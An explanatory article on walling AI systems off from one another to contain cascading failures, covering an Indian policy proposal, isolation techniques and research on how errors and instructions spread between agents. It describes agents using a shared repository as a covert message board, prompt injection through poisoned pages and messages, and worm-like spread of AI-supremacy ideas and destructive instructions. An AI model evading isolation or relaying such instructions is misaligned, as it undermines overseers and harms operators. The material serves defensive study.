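# Partition walls between AI systems: isolation as a way to contain cascading failures

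## The proposal to wall AI systems off from one another

In AI policy, partitioning means keeping AI systems apart so that a failure in one cannot spread to the others. It is usually compared to a firebreak, a strip of land cleared so that a forest fire runs out of fuel before it reaches the next stand of trees. In January 2024, Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the Economic Advisory Council to India's Prime Minister, and two co-authors proposed partitioning all AI systems, including those that look safe. India has not adopted the rule. Whether it would work depends largely on how AI systems come to fail together.

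### Three systems and one model

Suppose a bank, a power company and a hospital in the same city each use AI. The bank's fraud detector scores card payments and blocks the suspicious ones. The power company's load forecaster estimates how much electricity the city will need tomorrow so that the company can buy it in advance. The hospital's scheduling agent books operating theatres, moves staff between shifts and orders supplies.

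The bank sends the power company daily totals of card spending, which are a fair guide to how busy shops and restaurants are. The power company warns the hospital when supply is tight, and on those days the agent postpones operations that can wait. The agent pays suppliers through the bank, where the fraud detector checks the payments. All three products run on the same model, which one AI company trained and rents out.

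An AI system here means a product or service in use, such as the fraud detector together with its data, its software and its permission to block payments. A model is the trained network a system runs on, a very large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Many systems can use the same model at once, as in the city, which has three AI systems but only one model. The hospital's system is also an agent, because it takes actions with software tools, often over many steps. The forecaster only produces a number, which somebody else acts on.

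Suppose the fraud detector fails on the first day of a big sale and blocks thousands of honest payments. Recorded card spending collapses, so the forecaster's estimate for the next day comes out too low. The power company buys too little electricity and by the afternoon has to issue a shortage warning, and the hospital's agent postpones forty operations. Nobody at the hospital knows that the trouble began with the fraud detector. This is a cascade, a failure in one system that causes failures in others, which may cause more. The fault spread by transmission, along the connections between the systems. A partition is a technical or legal barrier that stops or limits what passes between two systems. A partition at either link in this chain would have spared the hospital.

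Walls between AI systems do not prevent failures that begin in a component the systems share. Suppose the AI company updates the model they all use, and the new version misreads decimal points. The fraud detector, the forecaster and the agent would all go wrong at once, even if the bank, the power company and the hospital had never exchanged data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### The working paper of January 2024

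Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024), in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, start from the claim that AI is a complex adaptive system: many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from the parts. Ant colonies, brains and cities are their other examples, along with financial markets, which get a chapter. They are unhappy with every existing approach to regulation. American self-regulation and British reliance on non-binding principles lack teeth, in their view, and Chinese control is bureaucratic and closed. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into levels of risk, which they think nobody can assign reliably in advance. They offer five principles instead:

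1. Regulators set limits on what an AI system may do, and partitions keep distinct systems apart.
2. People keep the power to halt or redirect a system, and high-risk actions need the consent of several qualified people.
3. Developers open core algorithms to outside experts, publish factsheets about their systems and submit to regular audits.
4. The law settles in advance who is liable when a system malfunctions, and operators report incidents in a standard form.
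5. A specialist regulator with a broad mandate watches how AI develops and keeps a national registry of algorithms.

Most of this comes from financial regulation. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when an index moves past a set threshold. Companies publish audited accounts, boards answer for what their companies do, and India has a dedicated market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). The paper lists partitions among the strategies that AI policy could take from markets, but its precedent for them comes from forests, and it names no wall between financial firms as a precedent.

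### What the text on partitions asks for

The proposal takes up less than a page. Sanyal and his co-authors want to keep a malfunction in one system from growing into a systemic failure, and they expect partitions to stop it as firebreaks stop a fire. Unusually, they would partition all systems, "regardless of the perceived risk". This rule, universal separation for short, follows from their distrust of risk ratings. Under it, the power company in the example would lose its feed of daily spending totals from the bank even if it showed that the totals were harmless.

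The proposal also extends beyond AI, calling for strict segregation of "AI and automated/Internet of Things (IoT) systems". The Internet of Things consists of ordinary devices with sensors and a network connection, such as electricity meters and hospital pumps. It is unclear whether this means separating every automated system from every other, or separating AI from the devices. On the second reading, the load forecaster would lose the meter readings it needs to be useful.

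The proposal is inconsistent about how strict the rule should be. It accepts that an Internet of Things may exist, but says the state should discourage an "Internet of Everything", which would join devices, data, people and software in one network. A few lines later, it states an intention to prohibit a "super-connected" AI system, or one with global or "source-to-delivery" integration (presumably a single system that runs a supply chain from raw material to customer). The conclusion says "we may never allow" the super-connected internet. A tax or a procurement rule might be enough to discourage a connection, while a ban requires someone to inspect for violations.

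A phrase in the authors' summary suggests that some traffic might cross the walls. They write that manual overrides let people intervene when AI systems behave erratically "or create pathways to cross-pollinate partitions". This could mean that people may open a path between two partitions when they see a need, or that the misbehaving systems make the paths and people should close them. If the authors meant the first, they had in mind something like a gateway, a controlled crossing that admits only specified kinds of traffic, but they do not describe one.

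The proposed technical means are containerization and virtualization. A container packages a program with the files it needs and restricts what else on the computer it can reach. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. Both are standard tools that keep programs on one machine from interfering with each other. But the bank and the power company already have separate machines. The daily feed connects them, and a fraud detector inside a container can still send it. To cut the feed, someone has to block the network traffic or forbid the exchange.

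The proposal also never defines "distinct", although the rule depends on it. In its example of AI systems affecting each other, a search algorithm chooses the settings for a separate face-recognition algorithm, so an unexpected change in the search algorithm would drastically alter the recognition system. If these are two distinct systems, a strict partition makes the arrangement impossible, because the search algorithm exists to change the other one. If they are one system, a developer can escape the rule by describing any bundle of connected programs as a single product. It is also unclear whether the city's three products are distinct, since they have different owners and purposes but contain the same model.

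The summary also proposes walls "within deep learning AI models". These models are networks of simple numerical units arranged in many layers, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The chapter on partitions does not return to this proposal. It is hard to see where such a wall would go, since training tends to spread any one ability over a great many connections that also serve other abilities. This is unfortunate, because the model is the one thing the bank, the power company and the hospital share, and none of the other proposed partitions is close to it.

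Some of the paper's other recommendations would even add to what AI systems have in common. It recommends a national repository of algorithms and open sets of training data, so that Indian developers have something to build on. This may well be good for innovation, but each developer who takes up the same algorithm adds one more system that could fail with it. The paper is also inconsistent in rejecting risk ratings, since its chapter on accountability has a passage about "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level".

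### Whose proposal it is

The working paper is number 26 in the Council's own series, but according to its second page, the authors alone are responsible for the contents, and neither the Council nor the Government of India endorses the facts, figures or opinions. Sanyal was a member of the Council, Chirag Dudani was an assistant consultant there, and Pranav Sharma was a consultant at the Indian National Science Academy. Despite the disclaimer, the lawyer Rahul Matthan attributed the proposal to the Council in his Mint column *CAS Regulations for AI*, where he objected that the paper overlooks essential features of modern AI.

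Sanyal and Dudani (2023) had proposed partitions a few months before the working paper, in *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a column for the Hindustan Times. Swarajya's *'Distinct Regulatory Framework From US And EU'* (2023) lists the column's five principles for AI policy, which are an early form of those in the working paper. The first calls for partitions that "isolate systems to contain failures", a more modest proposal than strictly separating all systems from one another.

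This was a minority view within the government. For *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars and held discussions with others. They found several competing positions inside the establishment. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads on technology regulation, favoured a light touch, and Mohanty and Sahu cite the working paper as an example of the factions that wanted more regulation. They also report broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now. Senior officials, including the IT minister, supported regulating AI systems according to their risk, whereas the proposal would separate all systems regardless of risk.

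### From every system to every sector

On a podcast in July 2025, Sanyal still rejected the European approach of categorising risk and still wanted circuit breakers, audits and human overrides, according to Business Today's *'SEBI for AI'* (2025). But he now placed the walls between sectors, with financial AI kept apart from infrastructure AI, and spoke of firewalls between AI "domains". He warned of an "Internet of AI Things" in which one failure could disrupt transport, power and finance together.

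Both versions would cut the links between the bank, the power company and the hospital, because they belong to different sectors. The change matters a great deal within a sector, however. The 2024 rule would require the bank to wall its fraud detector off from its own credit-scoring system. The 2025 version would let the two stay connected to each other and to other banks' systems, so a fault could spread through the whole financial sector before reaching a wall.

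Thirty AI systems, ten in each of three sectors, form 435 possible pairs. Universal separation puts a barrier between the systems in every pair, while the later version, sector walls, separates only the 300 pairs that cross sectors and leaves the other 135 open. Sector walls are therefore much less burdensome, but they provide less containment. They also need a different classification, by sector, and someone will have to decide, for example, whether a system that bills households for electricity belongs to finance or to infrastructure.

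Sanyal's example was the previous year's outage, when an update to a cloud service brought airports and cash machines to a standstill. He argued that if ordinary code can do that, a failure in an AI system that no human fully understands would be far worse. This is a fair warning about dependence on software, but an odd argument for silos. The airports and cash machines failed because both relied on the same software, not because the failure spread from one to the other, so a wall between aviation and banking would not have kept either running.

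### What India did next

In November 2025 the ministry published its own framework, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. The guidelines take nearly the opposite position from the working paper, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee concludes that existing laws can deal with many of the risks and that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. The guidelines rely mainly on voluntary measures, in proportion to the risk of harm. A low-risk application may need only transparency reports and a channel for complaints, while high-risk uses in health or finance may call for more.

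The guidelines do not propose a partition between AI systems, either universally or by sector, though two passages come close. In the first, the committee warns that advanced AI systems may communicate with each other through covert protocols or work together in ways that amplify security threats. Its remedies are monitoring standards, audit trails and human decisions at critical points, all of which leave the connections in place. In the second, on settings where machines act too fast for human oversight, such as high-speed trading, the committee suggests considering "circuit breakers, automated checks, or system-level constraints". A circuit breaker can cut a connection, but it does so after something has gone wrong, whereas a partition would already be in place.

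The committee lists systemic risks, by which it means disruption to the supply of AI through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. This category does not include a fault that spreads from a bank to a hospital. In general, the guidelines favour connection over isolation. They recommend building AI into India's digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange, partly to promote interoperability, which is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange data and work together.

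The committee's members almost certainly knew about the alternative. The working paper's acknowledgements thank two of them, Ravindran and Matthan, and a third, Amlan Mohanty, had written about the paper a year earlier. The guidelines contain measures similar to other parts of Sanyal's programme, including human oversight, incident reporting and clearer liability. However, they leave enforcement to the existing sectoral regulators instead of the single specialist regulator Sanyal proposed, and add a group to coordinate policy among ministries.

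Sanyal himself does not always mention partitions. In Outlook Business' *Need Sebi-Like Regulatory Model For Artificial Intelligence*, his remarks cover the regulator, manual overrides, audits and accountability, but not separating systems. In June 2026 he told a conference that AI is an uncertain and complex system and should be regulated as one. Punjabi Jagran (2026), a Punjabi-language newspaper, ran its account under a headline to the effect that strict rules alone will not stop AI's mistakes and that those involved with AI must take responsibility.

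Meanwhile, the government has moved away from its position that no law is necessary. In April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that a new official body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, would argue for a unified legal framework. By July, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, who wrote the foreword to the guidelines, thought the time had probably come "to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). In September, Anil Kumar Lahoti, the head of the telecom regulator, came closer to the worry about shared components than anyone on the drafting committee had. He said that more intelligence in the network must not create a "new single point of failure" and that services should continue when an AI function stops working (The Pioneer, *AI offers huge opportunity, but safeguards,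 human oversight essential*, 2026).

On 23 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warrant a law and that a consultation paper would follow in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Earlier that month he had said the paper would cover AI safety, deepfakes, harm to users and a "human-first" approach, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

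## Kinds and degrees of separation between AI systems

To enforce the rule that Sanyal and colleagues propose, a regulator would first have to determine which units a partition separates, which channels between them it closes, and how strong the barrier is. Running two programs in separate containers on one server and forbidding two companies by contract to share data are both forms of separation, but they prevent quite different failures.

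### Units and channels

The smallest unit that walls could separate is a single running copy of a model. AI companies serve their customers from many identical copies, so a crash in one need not interrupt the others. The larger units are the agent, the product (which may contain several agents), the company and the sector. Larger units leave more systems connected inside them. Walls between sectors, for example, leave the bank's own systems connected to each other. If the rule instead separates agents, and the hospital's scheduling product has one agent for operating theatres and another for staff, the hospital has to put a wall between those two agents, inside a single product.

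The units can affect one another through at least six kinds of channel.

| Channel | Example in the city | What closing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The power company's shortage warning reaches the hospital's agent | Blocking traffic between the two |
| Tool calls | The hospital's agent uses the bank's software to pay a supplier | Withdrawing access to the payment tool |
| Shared memory | Two hospital agents write to the same file of notes | Giving each agent its own store |
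| Data feeds | The bank sends daily card totals to the load forecaster | Stopping the feed |
| Training data | The forecaster's next version learns from old card totals | Keeping one system's output out of the other's training set |
| Computing resources | Two systems run on one server and the first uses up its memory | Separate machines, or fixed quotas |

Closing one channel between two systems does little if another stays open. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a chain of four agents, all running on the same large language model (LLM), which plan a task, carry it out, add specialist work and check the result. Each agent had its own instructions and its own context, the text the model works from. The experimenters put contaminated content into the planner alone, so any contamination that reached the other three must have come through a shared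 registry, the results of tool calls or ordinary messages. A vendor could accurately describe these agents as having isolated contexts even though all three channels were open.

Training data is the slowest channel and the hardest to close afterwards. If the load forecaster was trained on a year of faulty card totals, cutting the feed prevents further damage, but the existing errors remain until the power company retrains the forecaster.

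### Barriers from air gaps to contracts

The strongest barrier is an air gap, meaning that no network connects the two systems. In July 2026, American, Australian, British and Canadian agencies advised operators of critical infrastructure on isolating their most important equipment. Waterfall Security's *Advice for isolating vital systems* highlights a line in that guidance that calls physical isolation the most effective form of protection. People can still carry data across an air gap, for instance on memory sticks or engineers' laptops, and software updates have to get across somehow. The hospital also rents its model over the internet, so behind an air gap it would need its own copy, which would have every fault of the original.

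A one-way data link lets information out but not back in. In the usual hardware version, one end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so no software error can reverse the flow. A power station can publish its readings through such a link while outsiders have no path to its controls. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out eight principles for operational technology, the computing that runs physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The last principle is to have an isolation plan, and Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* reports that the discussion of such plans covers one-way hardware, which Waterfall sells. A one-way link would not have protected the city, however, because the failure travelled in the same direction as the data. The bank's feed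 to the power company and the shortage warning to the hospital already run in only one direction.

The two techniques in the Indian proposal, virtual machines and containers, differ in whether they share a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for the programs running on it. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor divides the hardware among the machines. Containers share the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in it affects every container on the host at once. According to the security firm SecureLayer7's *Containers*, virtual machines give a stronger boundary but perform somewhat worse. TechBeacon's *Container security*, which summarises advice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends running as few operating system components as possible on the host, because fewer components mean fewer flaws. This is sensible,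 but the containers still share a kernel. Tencent's Cube Sandbox avoids the problem by giving each AI agent its own kernel.

Both techniques also leave network access open by default. Anthropic's engineers argue that an agent needs barriers around both its files and its network access, since a compromised agent can use whichever is open to get past the other barrier.

A gateway with fixed message formats limits what the traffic can contain. Suppose the power company's gateway accepts only one number a day from the bank, within set limits. This removes most of the ways one system could take control of another, but the number could still be wrong. A range check would probably have caught the collapse in recorded card spending, but would have missed an error of five per cent. Agents that exchange ordinary language are much harder to put behind a gateway, because a harmful instruction can look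 like an innocent sentence. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia that considered firewalls to screen what agents send and receive, and monitors that would work like antivirus software. They judge that none of these tools is mature enough for confident use.

Limits on delegation are a weaker kind of barrier, for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe a system in which permissions can only shrink on the way down. When a parent agent creates a child, the child's permissions obey the rule

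Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent),

where Scope is what an agent may do on the present task and Grant is what the administrator ever allows that agent to do. Say the hospital's agent may order supplies and make payments, and it creates a purchasing agent that the administrator allows to order supplies, make payments and read staff records. The overlap is orders and payments, so the purchasing agent cannot open the staff records on this task. The software on each host computer also enforces deadlines and quotas, and stops a task that exceeds them.

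Other limits cap how far one fault can spread, which security engineers call its blast radius. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends setting such caps in advance for connected agents. Anthropic's service for managed agents limits how many levels deep agents can delegate and how many can run at once in a session. A cap limits the damage but leaves the channel open. If the hospital had allowed its agent to postpone at most ten operations a day, the false warning would still have arrived, but thirty of the forty patients would have kept their appointments.

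Legal separation means that different operators run the systems, or that operators are forbidden to exchange certain things. The barrier is only as reliable as the inspection that enforces it. Legal separation can also make containment harder, as a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government suggests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments of agents by the minimum common governance that binds them. An organisation that governs every agent can act on the whole system. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can do so alone, and on the open internet no central authority can. The bank, the power company and the hospital are about as legally separate as organisations can be, so on the day of the sale nobody could see or stop the whole chain.

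### Standing walls and emergency walls

An operator can also leave systems connected in normal times and prepare to cut the links in a crisis. Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disconnect their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. The July guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), covers the steps for doing so. New Zealand's cyber security centre adds in NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* that isolation can also contain an incident already under way and lets operators rebuild compromised systems safely.

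Most of the work of isolating a system comes before the emergency. A plant may depend on the office network for the correct time or the list of who may log in, and it will then stop when the connection is cut. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water utilities to map every connection, remove the dependencies that isolation would break, test a plan that cuts links in stages, and keep a paper copy of it. For the hospital, the rented model is such a dependency. Cutting the internet connection would block false warnings but also stop the scheduling agent from working, so the hospital would need staff who can still book theatres by hand.

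Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, extends the idea to whole countries. He wants governments to prepare network segmentation, the division of a network into zones whose links can be cut, and to agree in advance on how to sever connections across borders. If the cut-off mechanism is itself compromised, he wants it to default to disconnection. This is the right default for a trading algorithm, but disconnecting a hospital or a power grid on a false alarm could do more harm than the fault the cut-off is meant to contain. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks automatic cut-offs are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns because false positives would do too much harm.

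An emergency wall also closes late. Zhan and colleagues stress that by the time an alert identifies a faulty agent, others may already have read its output and be about to act on it. A standing wall has no such delay, but its users have to do without the connection even when nothing is wrong.

### Guardrails, sandboxes and circuit breakers

Policy papers often mention partitions together with three other safeguards. The Indian proposal distinguishes partitions from guardrails, which limit what a single system may do. Sanyal and colleagues give the example of keeping AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons. A system can stay within all its guardrails and still pass on a mistake. The fraud detector only blocked payments, which it was permitted to do, but the false totals still went out.

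A test sandbox is a closed environment in which developers try out a system before release. It surrounds one system, or one group, for the length of the test. Jenkins and colleagues point out that testers worry about an agent escaping, whereas an agent in use may deal with other agents as part of its job and can persuade or exploit them without escaping. The separation between agents inside a test sandbox can also have gaps, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used a shared software repository as a message board in July 2026. The "regulatory sandbox" in the Indian paper is a trial under a regulator's supervision and need not involve a technical barrier.

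A circuit breaker that cuts a connection between AI systems may create an emergency wall between them. Gruetzemacher reserves circuit breakers for accidents, which should stop spreading once the connection is cut, and designs them to reset quickly. For an AI system that is actively resisting control, he prefers deliberate measures that stay in force until people have verified that the threat is over. The terminology is far from settled, though, and his own list of circuit breakers includes sandboxing and checkpoints where a human has to approve the next step.

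### Where the boundary between agents lies

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey research on agents up to June 2026 and sort it by the place where isolation first breaks down. They distinguish five boundaries:

- **User and agent:** a user's request should not override the instructions of the developer.
- **Agent and tool:** the output of a tool should inform the agent without directing it.
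- **Agent and execution:** a check should stand between the model's decision and its effect on the world.
- **Agent and agent:** a message from one agent should count as a contribution, and the others should not obey it automatically.
- **System and environment:** web pages, emails and documents should remain things the agent has read, with no authority over it.

Two AI systems can interact at boundaries other than the fourth, although the fourth boundary seems the natural place for a partition between them. When the hospital's agent pays a supplier, the bank's fraud detector acts as part of a tool. When one system reads a page that another has published, they interact through the environment. A rule that covered only direct communication between agents would miss both cases.

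Jing and colleagues also formally define a breach. Each interface has a contract Γ = (T, A, C, S), which sets how far the receiving side may trust what arrives, what authority it carries, which capabilities it may use and what stored state it may change. A transfer violates isolation only when it exceeds one of these limits, so crossing the boundary is not in itself unsafe. Universal separation takes nearly the opposite view and treats the crossing as the problem.

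The definition covers attacks better than honest mistakes. If a shortage warning carried a hidden instruction to pay an invoice, and the hospital's agent obeyed, the warning would have exceeded its authority. But the warning in the example was just wrong. It came from the right sender in the right format and contained no improper request. It seems to have broken no term of the contract, so isolation in this sense would not have saved any of the operations.

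According to the survey, tests of the first and last boundaries are fairly mature, while isolation between agents has been studied less systematically. This is probably partly because experiments on it are harder to compare. How fast a fault spreads among agents depends on who sends messages to whom and what memory they share, so a result for one arrangement may not hold for another. Agents also summarise and store what they receive, which makes faults hard to trace to their source. Many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, although serious failures often cross several.

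### Three hard cases

Suppose two banks rent the same model from the same AI company through separate accounts. The banks are separate companies with separate products. They are also well separated against transmission if the provider keeps their data apart, because ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so one bank's questions do not affect the other's answers. A surge of requests from one bank could still slow the service for both, and information from each bank could reach the other if the provider trains later versions on customers' data. The banks have no separation against a fault in the model, because both use it. Giving each bank its own copy on its own air-gapped computers would close the two remaining channels, but both copies would still contain the fault.

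The second case is one agent that directs ten sub-agents. Its seller will call it one system, so a rule that separates products would not divide it. A rule that separates agents would apply to eleven units, which form 55 pairs. Ten of those pairs join the director to a sub-agent, and the system cannot work without those links. The other 45 join sub-agents to each other, and the operator can forbid them to communicate directly. This ban is only partly effective, because the director can copy a false result from one sub-agent into the instructions for the next. Sub-agents may also share a workspace or a memory. In the design that Zhan and colleagues describe, permissions pass down a tree from parent to child but data moves between branches, so the permission rule alone cannot contain bad data.

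They therefore keep a record of which agent has read what, so that an operator who discovers a fault can trace where the bad data went. Without the record, the operator must either stop only the faulty agent and miss those that have already used its output, or stop the whole team and lose the good work with the bad. In their smart-home test, a planning agent supplied a corrupted schedule and an assistant read it, while a third agent ran other devices without reading it. The record made it possible to stop only the commands that the schedule had affected. The eleven agents in the example could be separated in the same way, after a fault is found and only as far as it has spread.

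In the third case, one AI system writes web pages and another reads them. The two have no private link, and their owners may not know of each other. The systems are distinct on almost any definition, but they are not separate, because text passes from one to the other and may contain errors or instructions. Jing and colleagues would place a poisoned web page at the boundary between system and environment. The reading system's owner can treat all pages as untrusted or block access to the web. But a regulator could not order a partition between these two systems without knowing which system wrote which page. Web pages also end up in training data, so their text may reach even a system that never goes online.

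In all three cases the answer depends on the unit and the channel, so a law that uses only the words "distinct" and "separate" would leave the important decisions to whoever interprets it. A workable law would have to specify both. For example, it might forbid companies in different sectors to let one another's agents take actions, but allow data feeds through a gateway.

### Walls inside a model

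The proposal to build partitions within deep learning models assumes that a model has compartments, or that developers could give it some.

Researchers can partly locate functions in a trained network. They may silence a group of units and see which abilities get worse, or copy the internal activity from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. With these methods they have found small groups of components that matter a great deal for a particular task, and they can sometimes alter a single fact that a model has learned, such as the city where a building stands. This is useful for diagnosis, but the components may also do other things, and the rest of the network may contribute to the task. Silencing one part may have little effect because other parts compensate. Editing one fact can disturb related facts or fail to update them, and the layers where a fact appears to be stored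 are often a poor guide to where an edit works best.

The architecture is a more basic obstacle. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers that all later layers read, so an error in an early layer can reach every layer after it. A wall that blocked the error would also block the correct results unless some component could distinguish the two, and a component that did so reliably would be more useful than the wall.

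Mixture-of-experts models look more promising because they have visible divisions. Some of their layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each of these layers and uses two at a time. This design is meant to save computation by leaving most of the network idle for any given token. Mixtral's developers found no obvious division of the experts by topic, such as law or medicine, though the experts in some later models specialise more.

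Even a perfect division by topic would not isolate faults. The experts' outputs go back into the same running set of numbers, and the next layer may send the result to any of its own experts. All the experts depend on the same routers and on the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. They also learn together from the same data, so a bad batch of training examples can damage many of them at once. If an update taught the model to misread decimal points, there is no reason to expect the error to stay in one expert, or the bank, the power company and the hospital to use different experts.

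Developers can train networks to be more divided. With gradient routing, they decide in advance which part of the network may learn from which examples, so that knowledge of a dangerous subject, for example, collects in a part they can later delete. This is probably the closest thing to a partition inside a model. But developers must know beforehand which ability they want to confine, so they cannot plan a partition for a fault they did not foresee.

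A cruder form of separation gives each customer a separate add-on, a small set of extra numbers trained on that customer's data, while everyone shares the underlying model. A mistake in one customer's add-on then affects only that customer, but every customer is still exposed to mistakes in the shared model.

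## How a failure passes from one AI system to another

A failure can pass between AI systems without any of them breaking down. One system sends out a wrong or hostile output, and another accepts it as a fact or an instruction, then acts on it or stores it. What the second system produces next is based on the bad output and may be passed to a third system. For example, the city's load forecaster worked as intended but used a wrong figure from the bank.

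*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incident reports from AI products with several components, and many follow this pattern. At one company, a scheduled job changed the model that indexes documents for search but not the one that encodes users' questions. The search component kept returning documents, but they no longer matched the questions, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. In 51% of the incidents, the product passed its health checks while its output was wrong. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

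*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs by teams of agents and finds a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Typically, one agent forms a wrong belief about the task and sends it to another, and the belief then leads to an action. Of the 29 runs from a system called Magentic-One, 90% contained contradicting evidence that no agent used.

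What travels can be information, an instruction or extra work, and walls do not work equally well against all of them.

### Information that gets worse on the way

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early demonstration that resembles the game of telephone. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is a poor guide to how a current model would handle a plain hand-off, because GPT-3.5 is very old and a humorous rewrite can reasonably leave out some facts.

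Strong models that only have to relay a message now lose very little of it over repeated hand-offs. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested this with messages that each contained twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. A model had to pass all of them to the next copy of itself, which saw only that message. After six hand-offs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still had at least 97.3% of the facts with each of five message formats. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finished 18 to 37 percentage points lower.

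Zeng also planted a mistake, replacing a person's name in the message with somebody else's after the third hand-off. The wrong name remained through the last three hand-offs in 83 to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, but did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. Zeng ran this test only on the small model, but a better one would presumably copy the wrong name at least as well. Accurate relaying doesn't protect against a mistake that is there from the start, as it was in the bank's card totals.

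Most AI systems do more than relay information, and losses persist when they do. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), 19 models carried out long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted 25% of a document's content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. These models already have successors, which may do better. Each job used a single model, but a document passed from one company's agent to another's goes through much the same process.

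How much the damage matters depends on the receiving system's task. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model reworded clinical notes five times. Programs trained on the reworded notes still predicted hospital readmissions as well as before but became gradually worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail.

False claims can also circulate through published text. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four current models write short articles from a mix of true and false reports. In one arm, the models received their own articles as input for the next round, and in the other they received outside reports instead. By the fifth round, reusing the articles had raised the share that contained a complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, while the share that endorsed the claim fell by 8.33 points.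 The models tended to attribute the claim to somebody without saying whether it was true, which kept every detail available to the next model.

Liu then removed the false details from the recirculated articles, but the models kept repeating the errors about as often as before because the same claims were still arriving from outside. However, the outside material contained three false reports for every true one, a considerably higher proportion than in most newsrooms.

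Errors do the most harm when the receiver cannot go back to the source. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tests pipelines in which each agent sees only the output of the one before. After a single fault at the first stage, the pipelines retained between 23% and 67% of the fault-free result, depending on which of four small models they used. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) finds, with models of the GPT-4o generation, that most unrecoverable failures began with a bad plan in the first step. Hand-offs can lower accuracy even when nothing goes wrong, by up to 40 points according to *The Decomposition Tax* (2026).

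An agent that receives an error may amplify, weaken or correct it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in individual agents and used the results to predict how far errors would spread through a whole team. Across three models and six kinds of workflow, the predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. If this holds up outside the laboratory, an operator could learn something about a team's weak points by testing its agents before connecting them.

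### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A mistake spreads only as far as other systems happen to use it, but an instruction that tells systems to pass it on may keep spreading by itself, as a computer worm does.

Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which one manipulated image, given to one agent, spread through networks of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every affected agent affects one more in each round, the total doubles, so reaching a million agents takes about twenty rounds and reaching two million takes only one more. This leaves very little time to notice the spread and then build a wall.

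Current models are still susceptible, some more than others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one agent with a contagious idea in a team of six working on a software project. The ideas ranged from a deep love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The AI-supremacy idea took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to it.

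They also built chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting. The content being spread was an instruction to act on the agent's own computer, in some versions destructively. When the instruction was in the file that sets an agent's standing goals, over half of the attempts to pass it on succeeded, and the success rate stayed roughly constant along the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time and warned the other agent. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not reliably safer.

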